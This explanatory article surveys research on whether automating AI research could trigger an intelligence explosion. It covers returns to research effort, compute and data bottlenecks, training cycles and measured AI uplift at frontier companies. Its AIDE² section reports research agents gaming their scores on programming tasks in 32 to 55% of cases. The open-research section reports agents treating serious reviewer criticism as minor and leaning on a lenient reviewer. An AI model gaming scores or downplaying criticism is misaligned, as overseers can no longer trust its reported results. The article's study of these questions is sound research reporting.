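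The company figures better reflect the work AI would take over, because publishing papers is only a small part of developing a frontier model. But they cover only a few years, and Cunningham and colleagues had to guess part of the effort. They also had no data on how much companies spend running AI for research, which may be growing very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

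An r of about 1 is a reasonable central guess, but the evidence can't show whether the true value is higher or lower. If a shortage of experimental compute is a serious limit, r would have to be well above 1 for AI progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute fixed would lower all their estimates by about two-thirds, to below 1.

### Errors in the estimates

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because ideas move between fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers and which drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only language papers would leave out that work, but adding all computer vision papers would include a great deal that never helped language models.

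Leaving out researchers outside AI companies changes the estimate of r only if their numbers have grown at a different rate. Ho and Whitfill think university research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, total effort has grown more slowly than effort at the companies, and r is higher than an estimate based on the companies alone. For example, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, r is 1 when effort also triples and about 1.6 when effort only doubles.

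An r measured inside one company could also be too low for the industry, because ideas move between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a threshold related to r: an improvement in AI has to raise research productivity by more than the growing difficulty lowers it. Suppose an industry has two companies, and an improvement worth 1 at either leads to further improvements worth 0.7 at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain acceleration alone, since 0.7 is below 1, but together they could, since each improvement leads to others worth 1.1 in total.

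The growth of compute creates an error in the opposite direction, because some past gains depended on ever larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Counting the whole gain as research progress makes the estimate of r too high for a world in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

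Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. Raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms for ever larger training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they already had. Past data can't show how many such algorithms exist, since few people had much reason to look for them.

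Estimates of software progress also differ. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train image-recognition systems to a given standard halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Epoch AI estimates that it halved about every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate in both cases, using OpenAI's figure would lower r for image recognition from 1.4 to about 0.8, so progress would slow down rather than accelerate.

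Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, at least on particular tasks. Including them would probably raise the estimates of r. Accounting for reasoning models might also raise them, because Ho and Whitfill assume that software has improved at a constant rate, and reasoning models may have sped up that improvement.

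These errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. The error from growing compute is the most serious for a software-driven intelligence explosion, because it would have to happen under conditions that past data don't cover.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even an accurate estimate of r might not hold for millions of AI researchers. Economists developed the equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and the level of technology grow by a few percent a year. After full automation, research labor could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years.

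The equation puts no upper limit on how fast progress can be at any one moment as researchers are added, so under the equation a large enough workforce could double the quality of AI software in five minutes. With λ at 0.3, a million times as many researchers would make progress 63 times as fast, and a trillion times as many would make it about 4,000 times as fast.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it, test it and probably repeat the process several times. With a good simulator, they could test many changes at once and finish sooner.

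Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls tools like the simulator "parallelization technology". They let researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to coordinate them. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, so historical data would be of little use for predicting what happens when coordination becomes the limit.

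The outcome depends on how quickly these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition on r still applies.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the software itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation might make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

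In Trammell's model, an r below 1 also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. His argument therefore weakens the case for self-sustaining acceleration but not the case against it. He still expects automation to speed up research greatly and thinks an explosion is probable.

AI researchers would be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. A new copy would start with everything the original knows, and copies could exchange code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. After that, the number would rise only as fast as coordination tools improved.

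Like Lambert, Trammell worries that copies of one model think too much alike. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because they can train copies in different ways. Each copy could also get better at choosing experiments, which would speed up research without adding copies.

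*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further, arguing that new insights come one after another, so more copies don't help at all. Faster thinking would still help. The claim about copies seems too strong as a general rule, since people with different ideas have often worked on the same problem at once, and one of them has solved it sooner than a single person would have. But the argument supports Davidson and Houlden's assumption that making researchers 30 times as fast would help more than having 30 times as many.

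AI researchers that think faster still have to wait for each new model. In Burtsev's equations, however much research a company does, an extra improvement can multiply only once per development cycle, the time it takes for better AI to be put to work on the research. If each improvement leads to others worth 1.4 times as much, the gain can grow about twofold a year with six-month cycles and nearly fourfold with three-month cycles. This acceleration could be short, however. It ends when the multiplier falls below 1, which eventually happens as research gets harder unless a major discovery opens up a new line of research.

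No one has yet measured how many AI researchers can usefully work on one problem. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task and the same amount of time. The task could be to make the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that size increases. Past data mix the limits of working in parallel with the growing difficulty of research. This test would separate the two because every group would start from the same software and have the same amount of time.

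## Whether experiments, data and training time limit the speed

Even if millions of AI researchers never duplicated each other's work, they could spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If it replaces them with a million AI researchers and buys no more chips, each gets a tenth of a chip, or one chip for about two and a half hours a day. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, which could leave even fewer for experiments.

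Experiments already use most of the research compute at some companies. Epoch AI estimates that they took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. This shows that experiments are valuable, but better researchers might be able to manage with fewer of them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to the idea that such an explosion will happen.

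### How easily labor can replace compute

The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experimental compute. Economists often use this formula, in which σ (sigma) is the elasticity and w is the weight of compute:

research effort = (w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose compute and labor have equal weight and both start at 1. Labor then rises a million-fold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1:

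research effort = 1 ÷ (0.5/1 + 0.5/1,000,000) ≈ 2

A million times as many researchers get only twice as much done. If the elasticity is 1, the formula turns into a square root:

research effort = √(1 × 1,000,000) = 1,000

| Elasticity | Research effort if labor doubles | If labor rises 1,000-fold | If labor rises a million-fold | Most that extra labor could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
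| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 | 320,000 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the elasticity affects whether progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, because each doubling of the AI workforce adds only half a doubling of research effort. If it is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if research gets easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then make faster and faster progress.

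An elasticity below 1 still allows a large speed-up, but not one that keeps growing. At 0.8, for example, research effort could increase as much as 16-fold, which might allow several years of progress in one year before the growing difficulty of research slowed progress.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity from how companies change what they buy when prices change. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 buys 1.4 times as much compute per employee, while a company with an elasticity of 2.58 buys six times as much.

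They estimated the elasticity in two ways. When they assumed that researchers simply need compute, it was 2.58, so extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, it was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

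The same data can support both answers because compute got much cheaper while training runs got much bigger. If the price of compute halves but a frontier run needs ten times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. Throughout the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they needed raw compute, that share grew while the price fell, which is consistent with compute being able to replace labor. If they needed frontier-sized experiments, the share grew even though each experiment was getting more expensive, which suggests that labor couldn't replace them.

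| Version of the estimate | If researchers need raw compute | If they need frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to their main results. But with different compute prices, even the optimistic version gives an estimate of 0.89, and a value below 1 means there is a limit to what extra labor could achieve.

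The data on research compute are the weakest part of the analysis. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect either estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the pessimistic one, because assuming a constant ratio implies that every company always had enough compute for the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

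Taking the size of training runs into account completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if researchers needed only raw compute. This result counts against the optimistic version and is a reason to take the limit seriously, but 27 observations with a guessed input can't establish that the limit exists.

Chan and colleagues read the evidence the same way. They write that if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion isn't possible. Better algorithms alone wouldn't remove the limit, because they make experiments and training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

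### Getting more from each chip

AI developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu model this and find that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. To affect it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that a thousandth of the full size was enough one year and a ten-thousandth the next.

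Many useful ideas have also needed little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, that were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two openly released models. Developers could have produced half of them with only eight H100s, a common AI chip, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. But the requirements of the innovations that used significant resources doubled every year. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that needed little compute may have contributed much less than half of the progress.

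Better judgment could save compute too. Suppose one experiment in 20 now leads to an improvement, and AI systems choose experiments well enough to raise that to one in four. The same chips would then allow five times as many improvements. The most that better choices could increase the number of improvements is 20-fold, when every experiment succeeds, although better researchers might also find bigger improvements. Chan and colleagues add that AI could turn to approaches that need less compute, or to improvements that need no experiments.

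A company could also make its largest training runs smaller. If it halved them, the same chips could run twice as many near-frontier experiments, but the resulting model would be less capable. All of these savings would make an early jump in speed more likely, but they are weaker support for lasting acceleration, which requires the savings to keep growing.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

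Even after finding a better algorithm, researchers sometimes need more chips to get its full benefit. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to transformers. The other was a new rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more text.

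They tested this by training transformers and LSTMs with fewer than 30 million adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards. A modern transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM needed to reach an easy target, and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they credit the switch from LSTMs to early transformers with a 352-fold gain. All the improvements that help equally at every scale added only a factor of 2.6. Some of these small improvements also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains in their tests predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combination achieved 7.9-fold.

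Part of the measured "progress in algorithms" may therefore come from growth in compute. If a developer trains larger transformers every year without changing the algorithm, efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise when they are compared with a standard transformer. The apparent gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

A shortage of compute could also keep researchers from recognizing a good idea, because an algorithm that works best at large scale may look ordinary, or even worse than existing ones, in a small test. Careful researchers could have predicted the success of the transformer, one of the two big changes, because it was already well ahead in small tests and its lead grew as the target got harder. The other big change corrected an old rule for dividing compute, which had been wrongly extrapolated from models that were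 too small, among other errors. By 2023, following the old rule would have made developers 3.7 times less efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues' own figures are also extrapolations from small runs, and they don't cover reasoning models or anything else invented after 2023. Still, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts how damaging the problem could be. If algorithms would improve only half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of r has to be halved, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion. An r of about 1 would fall to 0.5, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

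### Running out of text

AI also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

Limits on data matter more if better data caused much of the past progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tested the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text collections reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI likewise thinks most software progress might come from better data. Most of the collections tested were selected from the same copy of the web, and developers can improve their selection from a fixed stock only so far. However, larger models may depend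 less on careful selection, and the test left out synthetic data, which AI systems write.

Forethought doesn't think an explosion would need ever more data. Better software lets a company reach the same ability with less data as well as less compute, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Forethought is more concerned about the quality of data. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from, but once AI is better than every banker, there will be nobody better to hire. AI would then have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time.

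Current models know how transformers work because they learned from an enormous number of tutorials, discussions and programs. A technique that an AI invented last week has no such literature, so an AI could match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on its own. It could write its own tutorials, but current models need far more examples than people do, and they often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing.

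Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion and therefore wouldn't prevent acceleration. For example, if three steps that would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and each would still be shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

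The argument works only if the delay stays proportional. If good examples became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human ability, the delay might grow from 50% to 100% to 167%, and the three steps would take 18 months in total. Forethought has no measurements that rule this out. Even the delay it expects would be a problem for the view that AI could become superhuman within a year, but not for the view that it could do so within several years.

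### Fields with slow feedback

AI can produce much of its own training data when a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. AI research has a similar advantage, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model improves.

Ideas are easier to test in some parts of AI research than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, where tests are quick, than with designing new kinds of networks, where a convincing test can be expensive. But the improvements that are quick to test may soon run out. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient on that chip. Progress might then speed up only until the remaining work is slow to test.

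In Chan and colleagues' model, acceleration requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, so it might not extend to other fields. They say biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

Forethought thinks AI could learn most other jobs quickly after an intelligence explosion. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from within four months. This would depend on AI first inventing a way to learn from as few examples as people need. Forethought expects a method developed on digital tasks to work on other tasks too, because learning methods have often worked in more than one domain. AlphaZero used the same method to master both chess and Go, and developers now use transformers, originally built for text, for images and robots.

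Recordings of people at work would help AI match them, but might not be enough to far surpass them. A video of the best surgeon doesn't show how patients do afterward, which AI would need to know to find a better operation. Companies may also refuse to share recordings that would help their competitors, although Forethought expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them.

### Training runs and the time between rounds

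If every improvement needed a new training run of three months or more, a company could complete at most four rounds of improvement a year. To make ten years of progress in one year, the company would need each new model to advance as far as models now do in two and a half years.

Companies can avoid some of this waiting. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from training that model further rather than from a new one. More efficient training could also shorten the runs, though a company that uses an efficiency gain this way can't also use it to train a smarter model. Eth and Davidson of Forethought think the two main obstacles to an explosion are long training runs and the fixed amount of compute, and that there are plausible ways around both. Chan and colleagues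 say it is unclear how much such methods can help.

Ord proves that, in his model, AI reaches infinite ability by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time and the gains from those rounds add up without limit. If the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and keep halving forever, they all fit into two years, and ability becomes infinite even if each round adds the same small amount. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the tenth taking a tenth as long as the first, they shrink too slowly. The first ten take almost three years and the first thousand take seven and a half. The total time keeps growing without limit, so ability never becomes infinite by a fixed date, however large the gains.

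Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. The fastest loops, in which an AI improves the software tools around it in seconds, would probably soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

The table shows the effect of a minimum round length, assuming each round doubles AI software efficiency and the first round takes a year.

| Months since the start | Every round takes 12 months | Rounds halve until they take 3 months | Rounds keep halving |
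|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 18 | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 24 | 4 times | 16 times | Infinite |
| 36 | 8 times | 256 times | – |
| 48 | 16 times | 4,096 times | – |

With a three-month minimum, growth speeds up for a year and a half and then continues exponentially at a much faster rate. Ord considers it plausible that growth would follow this pattern and later level off as AI approaches some limit. The minimum rules out infinite ability, but AI could still far surpass people within a few years. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

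He also suggests that governments require companies to report how long their rounds take, because test scores alone can mislead. If AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, its ability will never become infinite, though the first few months may make it look as though it will.

### Experiments that would settle the compute question

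AI companies could find out how much a shortage of compute would hold back AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so a company could vary the amount of AI labor instead. A company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be even cheaper.

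The survey would probably reveal little about the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort 1.33-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.41-fold if it is 1, and no manager could reliably tell these apart. But a million times as much labor raises research effort about 2-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1,000-fold if it is 1.

AI agents would allow a much better test, because a company can increase their number 100-fold. If the agents had no extra compute for experiments, research effort would rise about 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 10-fold at 1 and 35-fold at 2.58. The company could tell these outcomes apart even with noisy results. It would also have to vary the amount of compute, because agents that repeat each other's work would achieve less than the formula predicts even with plenty of chips.

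The test would have to include training runs of different sizes to resolve the contradiction in Whitfill and Wu's results. Agents could search for improvements using only small runs, and the company could then try the best ones in larger and larger runs. If the improvements held up, experiments wouldn't have to grow along with frontier models to remain useful. If more of the improvements failed at each larger size, additional AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips to run larger experiments.

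## How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI companies have not yet published an experiment like that. But since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have released data on how their own staff use AI, and outside groups have tested AI agents on research and examined a company's private records in one case. The results range from a 52-fold speed-up on one narrow task to almost no progress on open research questions, largely because they measure different things.

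### Code and agent hours

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was a few percent before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

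Commenters on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, also pointed out that work other than coding limits how much code an engineer can produce. If an engineer used to spend half the day coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, then even instant coding would at most double the amount of code produced. The engineer could produce eight times as much only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the day. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or much of the new code is code that people would not have bothered to write without AI.

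At least some of the work AI does is work that people wouldn't have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

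eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day, added up over agents that run at the same time. An agent that spends five hours on a dead end therefore adds as much to the total as one that spends five hours on a discovery.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. They had far more compute by then, so AI may not be the main reason. Changes in the company's technical support are better evidence of AI's effect. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. Agents have evidently taken over some work that used to interrupt both the researcher asking for help and the person giving it.

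### How much of the research AI leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude worked at that level on about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% and did none of the work fully autonomously.

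According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level of Claude's contribution. Claude was therefore grading its own contribution and could have made the same mistake on thousands of tasks. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures.

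Even if the grades are right, they don't show how much faster research goes. Suppose the percentages were shares of researchers' time. If the 26% now took people no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If AI also doubled people's speed on the 64% where it collaborates, research would go 2.4 times as fast. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is more informative than the 26% itself, because any bias in the grading probably affected both months.

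In six months of OpenAI's data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. These figures show that agents can't yet work unsupervised for long, but they are compatible with a large speed-up, because a researcher who corrects an agent once in an afternoon may still save most of the afternoon.

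OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. The automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028 would also work under human supervision.

### Staff estimates of their own speed

When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could have without any AI. Anthropic believes the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

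There are good reasons to doubt such estimates. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR experiment in which AI made experienced open-source developers less productive. The models in that experiment are long out of date, so it is weak evidence about Mythos Preview. In METR's own survey of technical workers in early 2026, the reported uplift was between 1.4 and 2.

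Even if the fourfold productivity uplift were real, AI progress would be less than four times as fast, because faster researchers don't get more chips for their experiments. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that researchers would have to work five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. It says the AI Futures Project's model would probably put the number at about eight. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40.

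If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, making researchers four times as fast would make progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast by the first two estimates, but only 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's.

### Tasks with a clear score

AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the result. METR measures performance on such tasks by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. According to Anthropic, the time horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, so it grows about eightfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour ones. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

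The measurements cover tasks much shorter than a research project, which can take months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is also only about a tenth as long if it has to succeed 80% of the time, and a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised for days needs them to succeed more often than that.

Mythos Preview sped up a small training program 52-fold. The size of such a speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the program was to begin with, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Anthropic considers it more meaningful to compare the result with those of people and earlier models on the same program.

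Anthropic has also let AI agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

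Research judgment is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

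The test favors the model because the researcher had chosen badly in all 129 cases. Anthropic also ran it on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better in only about 20% of those. If researchers choose badly at one decision in ten, a model with these success rates would do better than them at about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Such a model would be useful for second opinions, but it would often make things worse if it ran the project alone.

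### Open research questions

AI does much worse on research questions with no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

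The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data starts receiving a different kind of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and more money for experiments. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

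The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of GPU hours of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas.

The agents then abandoned those ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent half of its credit. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended accepting either paper, and it found many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they treated the most damaging criticisms like minor ones. Both gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.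 When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Two team members, Kapoor and Narayanan, also have a skeptical view to defend, though the team published the reviews and logs so others can check them. The more important limitation is that Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The team plans to test some of them on more papers, with better software around the models.

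How much these failures would slow an AI company depends on how much of its progress comes from open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Anthropic and its co-founder Clark argue that big new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from patient engineering. If so, agents could speed up most of the work while still doing open-ended research poorly.

### Whether an improved system is better at improving

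Recursive self-improvement requires each improved system to also be good at making the next improvement. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* with AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco AI.

AIDE² rewrites the program around a language model without changing the model itself. This program controls what the model tries next, what information it keeps and how it checks its work. In an inner loop, a research agent works on AI engineering problems with a fixed budget. In an outer loop, another agent rewrites the first agent's code, and AIDE² keeps the new version only if it scores higher on data that the inner agent never sees.

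In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks not used in the process, including one on weather forecasting. On separate programming tasks, it gamed its score in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original version.

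But the staff's agent did all the rewriting during those eight days, so the improved agents had not yet improved anything themselves. Comparing the eight days with two years is also misleading, because the eight days relied on the two years' work. Improvements became rarer over time. AIDE² kept two of the first six rewrites and five of the next 79. Two other runs produced only two and four improvements.

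Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test." The best version from the first 50 steps did the rewriting in three new runs, and the staff's agent did it in three others. All six runs started from the same code. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the staff's agent. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps instead of 40, which could mean it was faster, but three runs each are too few to tell. More runs would have cost too much.

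The result is compatible with either no gain or a modest gain in the ability to make further improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that in limited settings some systems can improve how they make later updates, but that no study has demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### The overall pace at Anthropic

The most direct approach is to measure whether AI itself is improving faster. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied private data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

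Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR puts Anthropic's rate of improvement at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it depends on which models the analysis includes and when the faster trend begins. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports earlier calculations by Anthropic that have the same problem.

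| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
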